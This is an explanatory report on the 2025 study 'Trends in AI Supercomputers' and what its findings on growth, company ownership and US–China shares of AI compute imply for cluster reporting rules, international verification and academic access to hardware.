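# What AI supercomputer trends imply for compute governance, according to James Sanders and co-authors

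## What the supercomputer study measured and how complete its data are

AI supercomputers are large installations of specialized chips on which companies, governments and universities train and run AI models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim gathered public information on about 500 of these machines from 2019 to 2025. They estimated how fast the leading ones had grown, who owned them and which countries they were in. Pilz, the first author, was at Georgetown University. Sanders and Rahman worked at Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI trends, and Heim was affiliated with Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Heim more broadly studies compute governance, which means using control over computing power, or information about it, to steer how people develop and use AI. The study is mostly measurement,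 but the four researchers also draw some brief policy conclusions about company reporting, researchers' access to hardware and the US lead.

"Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Training takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and the amount used to train the most notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, are processors built to do many of these multiplications at once, and they have unusually fast memory.

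The usual measure of a chip's or machine's speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second. The figure depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, because arithmetic is faster with less precise numbers. Pilz and colleagues mostly count 16-bit operations, of which an H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> (a million billion) per second. A machine's size in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that would match its performance. All these figures are theoretical maximums, calculated by multiplying the advertised speed of one chip by the number of chips. A machine with poor networking or immature software will run well below its maximum.

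### Definition, search and samples

To count as an AI supercomputer in the study, a system had to contain AI chips on one contiguous campus and reach at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time it began operating. The threshold moves because the hardware improves quickly. In 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with performance equal to about 3,500 H100s, so a system worth about 35 H100s could qualify. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, a 200,000-chip system built by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, and the threshold was 2,000 H100-equivalents.

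Sanders and co-authors chose the campus rule as a compromise. A single-building rule would have split up machines that span neighboring buildings, and they could not apply a fixed distance because they did not know the exact location of most systems. They also considered counting any set of chips capable of training a large model, wherever the chips were, but public reports almost never describe the network links needed to judge this. Because of the campus rule, the dataset does not capture decentralized training, in which a developer trains one model across supercomputers at several sites, as Google DeepMind reportedly did with Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI with GPT-4.5.

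James Sanders and co-authors found most of their candidate supercomputers with an automated search. A program ran Google queries such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" for consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and ran further searches country by country. OpenAI's GPT-4o then extracted the names and chip counts of any machines mentioned in the more than 20,000 web pages returned. This yielded about 2,500 potential systems, which the researchers checked by hand. They added machines from existing lists, chiefly the Top500 ranking of supercomputers and Epoch AI's database of notable AI models. Two Chinese-language analysts also searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The researchers withheld the Chinese search method and anonymized the Chinese entries because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or turned into malware.

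The full dataset had 825 entries. Sanders and his co-authors dropped 99 that fell below the threshold or otherwise didn't meet the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be on a single campus, 15 doubtful ones and 113 that were still only planned. The ownership and country shares are based on the remaining 470 systems, some of which predate 2019. The growth rates are based on only the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between January 2019 and March 2025.

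### The main results

The table gives the headline findings. Brackets hold 90% confidence intervals.

| Quantity | Finding | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.5 times a year [2.35–2.74] | 57 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times a year [1.45–1.78] | 57 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 times a year [1.49–1.71] | 57 |
| Power requirement | 2.0 times a year [1.77–2.15] | 57 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 times a year [1.76–2.11] | 57 |
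| Company-owned share of performance | about 40% in 2019, about 80% in 2025 | 470 |
| US share of performance, March 2025 | about 75% | 470 |
| Chinese share of performance, March 2025 | about 15% | 470 |

The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. More chips and better chips contributed equally, each by a factor of 1.6 a year. Power use grew more slowly than performance because each new generation of chips did more arithmetic per watt, with efficiency improving about 1.34 times a year. The performance of companies' leading systems grew 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.9 times for the public sector's.

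The 2.5 figure describes successive entrants to the top ten. The world record rose more slowly, by a factor of about 1.9 a year. Colossus had about 57 times the performance of Summit, which led at the start of 2019, a little more than six years earlier. The two rates differ because Summit and a few other machines from 2017 and 2018 lie well above the trend line. Pilz and colleagues do not know whether this anomaly is real or comes from thin data on the period. They left these machines out of the regression, and say that including them would probably have lowered the growth rate for chip numbers. The narrow intervals in the table do not reflect this choice of starting date.

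"Company-owned" refers to the owner of the machine, and a university can rent time on a company's machine through the cloud. Public owners held about 60% of performance in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, and partnerships between the two sectors held the share that neither owned alone. The size of the US lead over China depends on the unit. In 16-bit operations, the recorded US total was nearly five times China's. In H100-equivalents, which Sanders and co-authors calculated for this comparison from the lowest precision each chip supports, the US had 850,000 and China 110,000, a ratio of almost eight. The difference is presumably because chips that can't speed up by switching to 8-bit numbers score worse in H100-equivalents.

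### Estimating the power of Colossus

Owners had reported a power figure for only 15% of the systems. For the others the authors used a formula:

peak power = rated power per chip × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

System overhead covers the other equipment, such as ordinary processors, network switches and storage. Sanders and co-authors set it at 2.03 for every system, based on the specifications of one Nvidia server. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the electricity a data center draws to the electricity that reaches its computers. Most of the difference goes to cooling and power conversion losses. They assumed a PUE of 1.10 for specialized AI facilities in 2025.

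Colossus has 200,000 chips rated at 700 watts each, which gives 140 megawatts for the chips alone. The total is 284 megawatts with system overhead and about 313 megawatts for the whole site, which Sanders and co-authors round to 300. They compare this with the consumption of 250,000 US households. The comparison slightly overstates Colossus's consumption because it sets the site's theoretical peak against a household's average use, and supercomputers usually draw less than their peak.

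The overhead factor is the weakest part of the power estimate. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), a later guide to the same data, uses 1.82 instead of 2.03, which would lower the estimate for Colossus to about 280 megawatts. An error of this kind has little effect on the growth rate, because it changes every system's estimate by the same proportion. Where owners reported their power needs, the formula's results tracked the reported figures closely, with a correlation of 0.97. The cost estimates, built in a similar way from chip prices, are much rougher. Sanders and co-authors estimate that their cost figures, including the $7 billion for Colossus, are within a factor of three of the true cost.

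### Coverage

The dataset's most serious limitation is its incompleteness. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it captures 10–20% of all existing AI supercomputer capacity. To get this figure, they compared their chip counts with outside estimates of how many chips manufacturers had produced and how many the large companies had bought.

Coverage also varies widely by owner. The dataset includes 149,000 of the 350,000 H100s that Meta was reported to own, or 43%. It includes about 5% of Google's H100s, under 4% of the TPUs that Google designs for itself, and none of Apple's chips. Incentives explain much of this variation. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and gain from publicity about successful installations, whereas a company that deploys chips in its own buildings has little reason to describe more than a few of its most impressive systems. Sanders and co-authors could find a plausible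 machine for only about half of the 25 largest known training runs. They found none for GPT-4o or for any of Anthropic's Claude models on the list.

Because so much data is missing, a single machine can strongly affect the totals. Colossus alone accounts for about a sixth of all the performance in the dataset, and its 16-bit performance slightly exceeds the recorded total for China. Still, removing it would change the headline shares only modestly, lowering the US share from 75% to roughly 70% and the company share from 80% to roughly 76%.

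Sanders and co-authors do not analyze the shares of individual companies or chip types because they think uneven coverage could distort them too much, but they do trust the sector and country shares. They trust the sector shares because the shift toward companies is very large and the data probably understate it, since governments publish far more about their machines than companies do.

Some invented figures show how strong that bias could be. Suppose the dataset captured 12% of company compute and 50% of public compute. An observed split of 80% company to 15% public would then correspond to a true ratio of 80/0.12 to 15/0.50, or about 667 to 30. Leaving aside the partnerships, companies would own about 96% of the total, and overall coverage would be about 14%, which is within the authors' range. So the finding that companies own most AI supercomputer capacity still holds, and their true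 share is probably above 80%.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that the data may also understate the size of the shift. But if the same invented rates applied in 2019, when companies' observed share was about 40%, companies would already have owned about 74%. Their share would then have risen from 74% to 96%, an increase of 22 percentage points, compared with 40 in the dataset. Uneven coverage hides part of the shift only if companies became more secretive relative to governments over the period. That may well have happened, but the study does not measure it.

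The authors could check their country shares against an outside estimate for China. The market research firm IDC had estimated China's total 16-bit performance for each year from 2020 to 2024, and the dataset held between 10% and 20% of it throughout, about the same as its coverage overall. If coverage is similar in every country, the shares are accurate. The check is limited because the authors found no comparable total for the United States or any other country, and because coverage of China doubled from 10% to 20% between 2023 and 2024, which alone could change the Chinese share considerably. China's recorded share rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022 before falling back, and the authors are unsure whether these changes were real or appeared only in their data. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's figures in an analysis of AI investment, treated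 the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

Better support came in October 2026, when Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips had gone. According to *AI chips*, a page that collects Epoch AI's findings, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These figures count chips wherever they are installed, so they don't measure quite the same quantity as the study, but the American share is within a few points of the study's 75%.

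### The dataset's later fate

Epoch AI renamed the dataset "GPU Clusters" and has since deprecated it in favor of its AI Data Centers database, which launched in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub and initially covered 13 large US sites. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the older dataset relied mainly on company disclosures and press reports, while the new one uses satellite images and permits to verify capacity independently. Analysts count the cooling units around a building to estimate how much power the computers inside can use, then infer the number of chips from the power. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

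Newer data indicate that growth has sped up. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months for the top-ten systems in the study. Pilz and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to a leading system of about 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, but the record had already reached about 760,000 by late May. The two series are not strictly comparable, because the new database treats buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. It also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, so the deprecated dataset remains the main evidence for growth since 2019 and for the move from public to company ownership.

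## Should companies have to report their largest clusters?

Pilz and colleagues argue for company reporting because ownership of the leading AI supercomputers has shifted to companies, which often publish less about their research than public laboratories do. Governments may therefore struggle to follow how capable the newest models are. They also increasingly lack data on how much AI hardware their own country has. Pilz and colleagues think this gap hampers strategy, because a nation's competitiveness in AI depends more and more on the number and size of its top machines.

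In a brief proposal, Sanders and his co-authors write that one option would be to make companies disclose how powerful their biggest machines are and how much computing infrastructure they have in total. Governments could also collect intelligence on other countries' compute, which would show them how their own compares and might make future international agreements on AI easier to verify. The researchers don't suggest a size threshold or an agency to receive the reports, or say whether the public would see them.

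The dataset Sanders and co-authors compiled supports the premise that voluntary disclosure reveals little, since a systematic search found only 10–20% of existing capacity. Companies like to hide their capacity from competitors, and getting on the Top500 list requires running a benchmark on a machine that could otherwise be training models. But the coverage figure measures what a diligent outsider can find online, and officials may know more from contracts, permits or intelligence agencies. Sanders and co-authors did not test how much more officials know, or whether better information would lead to better policy.

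### Heim's case for governing AI through compute

The reporting idea comes from an earlier paper with 19 authors, among them Heim and Pilz but not Sanders or Rahman. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute is the easiest of AI's technical inputs to govern. The other two, data and algorithms, cost almost nothing to copy. Compute differs from them in four ways:

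- **Detectability.** A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before networking and cooling, and it needs a large building.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Governments have much less control over published ideas: in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.
- **Quantifiability.** Regulators can count chips and look up their speed. They have no comparable measure of researchers' talent.
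- **Supply chain concentration.** The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

According to Sastry and colleagues, these properties can give governments three capacities: visibility (knowing who is developing and using advanced AI), allocation (steering compute toward some projects or users and away from others), and enforcement (responding to people who break the rules). Company reporting mainly serves visibility, so it requires less of a government than most of the program does. Officials have to be able to find and count chips, but not to take them away from anyone.

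Sastry and colleagues describe four ways governments could gain visibility into AI compute. Governments could estimate capacity from public information, which is essentially what the supercomputer study does. They could also require reports from cloud providers and AI developers, keep an international registry of chips, or monitor what chips are doing with techniques that protect users' privacy. Sastry and colleagues judged public information too coarse to give a high degree of visibility on its own, and the low coverage of the supercomputer study, published 14 months later, supports that judgment. They disagreed among themselves about which of the other methods would be desirable.

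Most AI developers rent their chips, so a list of owners can leave out the people who train the models. Cloud providers know how much compute each customer uses because they bill for it. Heim went further on these providers in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argued that they should have legal obligations in AI regulation. One is "know your customer", which requires providers to check the identity of large customers, as banks do. Regulating providers could also affect computing abroad. Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and concluded that American operators give the US government influence over chips already installed in other countries, for which export controls come too late.

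Heim has also written about training-compute thresholds, which apply to the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas a cluster threshold applies to the speed of a machine. Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) regard training compute as the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve oversight. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a proxy for risk. Some narrow models could be dangerous even if trained with little compute, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires.

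Heim has been less certain about stopping people from assembling large amounts of compute. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in 2023, Rob Wiblin asked whether that would be practical. Heim called it an "open question", though he was encouraged by the scale involved, more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. His most recent statement on company reporting appears to be in the supercomputer study, which presents it as one option governments "could" take, a much milder position than the one he took on cloud providers in 2024.

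### The 2023 reporting threshold

The United States briefly had such a rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, told companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any large cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. As Sastry and colleagues summarize, a cluster counted if it could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and was in a single data center. Developers also had to notify the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

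The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision, so about 50,000 would reach the threshold. The table compares two machines from the study and one hypothetical cluster with both counts.

| Cluster | 16-bit operations per second | 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2024 cluster (24,576 H100s) | 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>: exempt | 4.9 × 10<sup>19</sup>: exempt |
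| Invented cluster (60,000 H100s) | 5.9 × 10<sup>19</sup>: exempt | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup>: must report |
| Colossus (200,000 chips) | 2.0 × 10<sup>20</sup>: must report | 4.0 × 10<sup>20</sup>: must report |

The choice of precision therefore determines whether a cluster of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s would have to be reported. Nvidia also advertises a higher 8-bit speed, which assumes that the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. At that speed, Meta's cluster would reach 9.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>, just short of the threshold. A workable rule would have to specify which figure applies.

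The order's two thresholds are well matched at 16-bit precision. Pilz and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 40% of a machine's theoretical speed. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Meta's exempt cluster could perform as many in just under four months, so a developer could train a model above the training threshold without owning a reportable cluster. The government would still have learned about the model through the training rule.

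A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. When Biden signed the order, the fastest machine in the study's data was Frontier, a US government system with about a seventh of the threshold speed. By the end of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's AI Data Centers database, the largest site was Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, about 15 times the old threshold. Regulators could instead set the threshold as a percentage of the leading system's performance, as Sanders and co-authors did when deciding which machines to include. The threshold would then rise as hardware improved, but whether a company had to report would depend on what its competitors had built.

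Operations per second are a poor measure of a machine's capacity for inference, which means running finished models for users. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale in China. It performs about a seventh as many operations per second as the H100 but matches it on some inference work because its memory is fast. They recommend judging inference capacity by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write data. A reporting rule meant to cover deployment as well as training would need to include both measures.

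### What current laws require

The newer American laws do not replace the cluster rule, because their main requirements do not include reporting the number, speed or location of a company's chips. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028.

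The European Union's AI Act comes a little closer to requiring cluster reporting. Developers must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, and they must document the compute used to train it. These rules apply to individual models, so they don't require companies to report spare capacity or the chips they use for inference.

The closest thing to infrastructure reporting is an EU framework for tracking data centers' energy and water use. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box*, a confidentiality clause added after industry lobbying lets companies withhold figures for individual sites from the public. Analysts can estimate a site's compute from its energy use if they know roughly what chips it uses. European officials may therefore be able to work out much of what Pilz and colleagues want governments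 to know, though the public couldn't check it.

### Whether satellites make reports unnecessary

One objection is that governments can already see the largest sites. AI chips are packed so closely that their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* concludes that a project of this size is much harder to hide than the Manhattan Project was. Epoch AI's satellite-based database launched with 13 sites, which held about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. The supercomputer study had captured roughly the same share with about 500 systems. The database's coverage has since risen to 46%.

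This weakens the case for reporting the location and approximate size of the biggest American sites, but it hardly affects the case for the rest of the proposal. More than half of the world's capacity is probably still missing from the database, and Sastry and colleagues point out that an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial building. Most large data centers also contain ordinary computers, which may be impossible to tell apart from AI chips in an image.

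Satellites also cannot show who is using a machine or for what. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which the study calls Colossus, from its competitor xAI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Satellite images of the roof would not have shown the change. An owner's report that omitted tenants would have missed it too, which is a reason to combine Pilz and colleagues' proposal with Heim's proposal on cloud providers.

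Companies could object that such reports would expose their secrets. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding every company's figures would be an attractive target for spies, and that its staff might later work for a competitor. But some of this information is already available. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a private model from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its data center estimates to companies. OpenAI has published the total power capacity of the data centers it rents, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated from this figure that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s.

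The danger of leaks depends on what companies must report. Total capacity and the location of a visible building are fairly harmless, but a list of who is training what, and when, would be much more valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. Reporting only capacity and location should take little administrative work, since a company that has spent billions of dollars on chips presumably knows how many it has. Broader requirements, such as monitoring workloads, would cost more and raise harder questions about customers' privacy.

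### Training across several sites

The revoked order applied to clusters in a single data center. Measured by 16-bit performance, a company with two linked sites of 60,000 H100s each would have exceeded the threshold in total but had nothing to report. Decentralized training would make this gap important. Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push developers toward decentralized training, and suggest that training capability may then have to be measured by each company's total compute rather than the size of individual AI supercomputers.

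The reporting proposal from Sanders and co-authors covers both a company's largest cluster and its total computing power. If developers can combine distant sites, the total becomes more informative, but the study has little data on it because its coverage of individual companies is uneven.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's analysts thought companies probably would not need decentralized training for another two years. They started from Grok 4, which xAI had trained on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run would need about 2.5 million after two years, and they estimated that a data center Microsoft was planning would have about twice that. The forecast has held up so far. At the same growth rate, the largest run would need 500,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, and each of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database had more than 750,000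 by the end of that month.

But even companies with enough capacity at one site might spread a training run across several to use spare power, as Epoch AI's analysts noted, and they called their forecast "far from clear". A rule based on single sites could work for a year or so and then fail without regulators noticing. A rule based on company totals would avoid this problem, as long as it counted rented chips. Google, for example, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, but about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves internal and outside customers.

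### Small runs and inference

Company totals would not give a full picture either, because final training runs use only a small part of the industry's capacity. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, not counting the experiments that precede a run. Inference takes up much of the remaining capacity. Sastry and colleagues cite older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference makes up 80–90% of the workload.

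Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) develops this into a challenge to compute thresholds in general. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. If they come to rely mainly on this method, training compute will no longer identify the most capable systems. That would weaken training thresholds much more than capacity reports, because inference also needs chips. Developers would also need giant data centers less, since inference is easier to spread across sites, and this would weaken any rule based on large sites.

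How much this matters depends on what a government wants to prevent. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes a far stricter regime proposed by a technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Developers would have to declare training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and runs above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal. At 40% of their theoretical speed, ten H100s could reach the lower limit in a month and 1,000 could reach the upper one, so reports on clusters of 100,000 chips would be almost useless for enforcing such limits.

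### Verifying international agreements

Pilz and colleagues also suggest gathering intelligence on foreign compute, which domestic reporting cannot cover. The US often imposed sanctions after Chinese supercomputers were announced, and in 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 list. The authors think the sanctions probably explain Chinese owners' growing secrecy.

Sastry and colleagues use the Cold War "missile gap" to show the danger of bad estimates. Americans overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, which created political pressure to build more of their own. Sastry and colleagues argue that better information about compute could prevent a similar mistake over AI, but concede that openness might intensify a race in some cases.

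An agreement would need more than a count of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes locating AI compute from checking that known compute is not being used for a large training run. Company reports and intelligence help mainly with locating compute. To check how it is used, inspectors need evidence from inside the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one way to collect that evidence, but the method works only on clusters that inspectors know about, and the paper leaves preventing undeclared clusters to other research.

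*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) avoids the single-site problem by treating thousands of high-end chips as one large cluster even when they are spread over many locations. It leaves small-scale computing aside, partly because verification there could mean intruding on consumer hardware. For an agreement limited to large-scale AI, company totals would give inspectors a baseline to compare with chip sales and satellite images. The supercomputer study could not provide that baseline because its data is missing so much capacity that an inspector could infer almost nothing from a machine's absence.

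## What company ownership means for public research

Companies' share of recorded performance rose from about 40% to about 80%, but public computing also grew. Epoch AI calculated from the same data that the total capacity of public clusters grew 1.8 times a year, or about 34-fold over six years, while companies' total grew 2.7 times a year. If both rates had continued from March 2025 to December 2026, public owners would now hold about 8% of capacity, leaving partnerships aside, or half their March 2025 share. A biologist who needs more computing than in 2019 can therefore probably get it, but a university team is much further from being able to train a model that rivals the best commercial ones.

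### Why companies pulled ahead

Pilz and colleagues think ownership shifted to companies because AI's economic value grew. In 2019 the largest machines were mostly government systems, such as Summit, that served many branches of science. Then OpenAI's GPT-3 and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot showed that large models had commercial uses. Investors paid for bigger machines, which produced better models, which attracted more users and more investment. Companies also needed hardware to serve those users. Major technology companies often build dozens of AI supercomputers, whereas governments usually build a few for research.

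The study does not test this explanation, but its cost figures are consistent with it. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, while Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines, cost $600 million each. El Capitan has 22% of Colossus's performance for about 9% of the price. That difference may be partly because the Colossus estimate is rough and public buyers often get discounts. Still, governments seem to have fallen behind because they spent less rather than because they bought badly. Their spending has not changed much since. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, describes a $1 billion deal between the US Department of Energy and the chipmaker AMD that covers two machines.

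Companies' leading systems have grown 2.7 times a year, and public ones 1.9 times. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time (p = 0.022). At these rates, the gap between the best company machine and the best public one doubles every two years. But comparing machines by 16-bit speed understates what government supercomputers can do. They also run physical simulations that need 64-bit arithmetic, and a machine can be excellent for that work while ranking low as an AI system.

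### Who trains large models

Pilz and colleagues worry that academics, who have contributed to AI progress and evaluated it independently, are losing access to the most powerful hardware. Their main evidence comes from *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), which Heim also co-wrote. It covers about 650 notable models and counts a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter among its contemporaries. Academic labs produced around 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s (Pilz and colleagues give the years as 2012 and 2023). In 2022, developers released 23 models with more than a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Companies working alone produced 16, and academic institutions working alone produced one.

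Academics lost their lead in large-scale training while governments still owned most of the hardware, which weakens the argument that ownership of the machines is what matters. Besiroglu and colleagues found that company-only teams had dominated large-scale training since 2017, yet public owners still held about 60% of recorded supercomputer performance in 2019. One academic-led team used Oak Ridge's supercomputers to train a large protein model, ProtT5-XXL, but with less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest company model.

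Large public machines are evidently not enough. Universities rarely employ the specialized engineers that big clusters need, and doctoral students in machine learning often work alone or in small teams. Besiroglu and colleagues also point out that academics pursue a wider range of questions, many of which don't need much compute. Some of the decline therefore reflects a division of labor.

Some universities have lost much more ground in AI research than others. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and universities ranked in the world's top 50 had increased their presence at major AI conferences since 2012. They attributed the divergence between large firms and less elite universities to unequal access to compute. A national program open to everyone might therefore help a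 small university more than a famous one.

### What renting would cost

Researchers can rent chips, but Pilz and colleagues say that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can be prohibitively expensive for academics. They give no rental price, but their hardware figures allow a rough estimate. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, or about $1 an hour if each chip runs constantly for four years. A cloud company's price also has to cover electricity, buildings, idle time and profit, so it might charge $2 to $3 per chip an hour.

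At that assumed price, 4,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $6 million to $9 million, far more than an ordinary research grant. That many H100s, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, would perform about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in that time, or 4% of the training threshold in Biden's revoked order. Renting 64 chips for the same month would cost roughly $90,000 to $140,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. The claim that academics can't afford to rent chips therefore holds for training near the frontier, but not for a lot of other research.

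### Which kinds of scrutiny need a cluster

Researchers can test how a finished model behaves just by sending it questions, and the developer's machines do most of the computing. To study its internal workings, they need a copy of the parameters and enough chips to hold them. A hypothetical open model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes and fit on two ordinary servers with eight H100s each. A published model can support a lot of research. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and according to Besiroglu and colleagues, the number of papers studying BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65.

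Large clusters matter more for questions about training itself, such as whether a dangerous ability came from particular data or whether a safety technique still works on bigger models. To answer these questions, researchers may have to train several versions of a model that differ in one respect. They can do this cheaply with small models, but the results may not carry over to large ones, so Pilz and colleagues' concern is strongest for this kind of research.

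The main obstacle to studying closed models is that developers keep the parameters secret, so even a professor with the whole of Colossus couldn't inspect them. All-company teams were also about 32 percentage points less likely than all-academic teams to release their code, according to an estimate by Besiroglu and colleagues from a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. Besiroglu and colleagues value academic scrutiny partly for its independence, and mention a Google employee who reportedly lost her job over a paper on the risks of large language models.

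Sanders and co-authors recommend third-party audits and "structured access", in which a developer lets outside researchers use a model under controls. Both are much cheaper than a supercomputer, but a company that can withdraw access at will keeps some power over its critics.

### Public machines

Besiroglu and colleagues also support publicly funded computing, which can save money through bulk purchasing. They want governments to reserve it for work that companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability (the study of how models work internally), safety, and models for neglected diseases or less widely spoken languages.

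The newest large American example is Horizon, at the University of Texas at Austin. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) describes it as the country's most powerful academic supercomputer and the largest investment in computing that the National Science Foundation (NSF) has ever made. It has 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The university advertises 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> 16-bit operations per second, twice what Epoch AI's figures for Blackwell chips imply, presumably because its figure includes multiplications by zero that the chips skip. By the supercomputer study's method, Horizon equals about 10,000 H100s. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take nearly ten months on the whole machine, which many teams will share.

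The Department of Energy builds bigger machines. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, it promised a 10,000-chip system called Equinox in 2026 and a 100,000-chip system called Solstice. The table compares both systems with Colossus 2, the largest company site, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s.

| Machine | Sponsor or owner | Status | H100-equivalents | Relative to Colossus 2 |
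|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | NSF | open to early users | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Equinox | Department of Energy | due in 2026 | 25,000 | 2% |
| El Capitan | Department of Energy | running | 44,000 | 3% |
| Solstice | Department of Energy | announced | 250,000 | 17% |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | running | 1,475,000 | 100% |

Not all public machines are open to academics, either. El Capitan mainly serves nuclear weapons research. SpaceXAI planned to add 660,000 chips in 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*), which is 165 times as many as Horizon has.

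Even a national laboratory expects companies to pay for a system of 100,000 chips. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reports that Argonne National Laboratory was looking for partners in July 2026 to build a center of that size for science, engineering and medicine. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months, ten times the cost of El Capitan. Pilz and colleagues would probably classify such a center as a partnership or a company system. The public share in their statistics could therefore keep falling while scientists gained a great deal of computing power.

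These projects are part of the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that it has more than $5 billion in federal commitments. Its priorities include energy, health and weapons design, so it does more for scientists who use AI than for researchers who scrutinize it. It may also reduce funding for other research, although the program's head, Darío Gil, disputed claims that his office was diverting such funds to it, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

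American states have smaller projects. New York's universities share a machine called Empire AI Beta, which came fully online in August 2026, according to the University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026). California's SB 53 provides for a consortium to design a public cluster called CalCompute. The plan is due by January 1, 2027, if the legislature funds the work. The law provides no money for chips.

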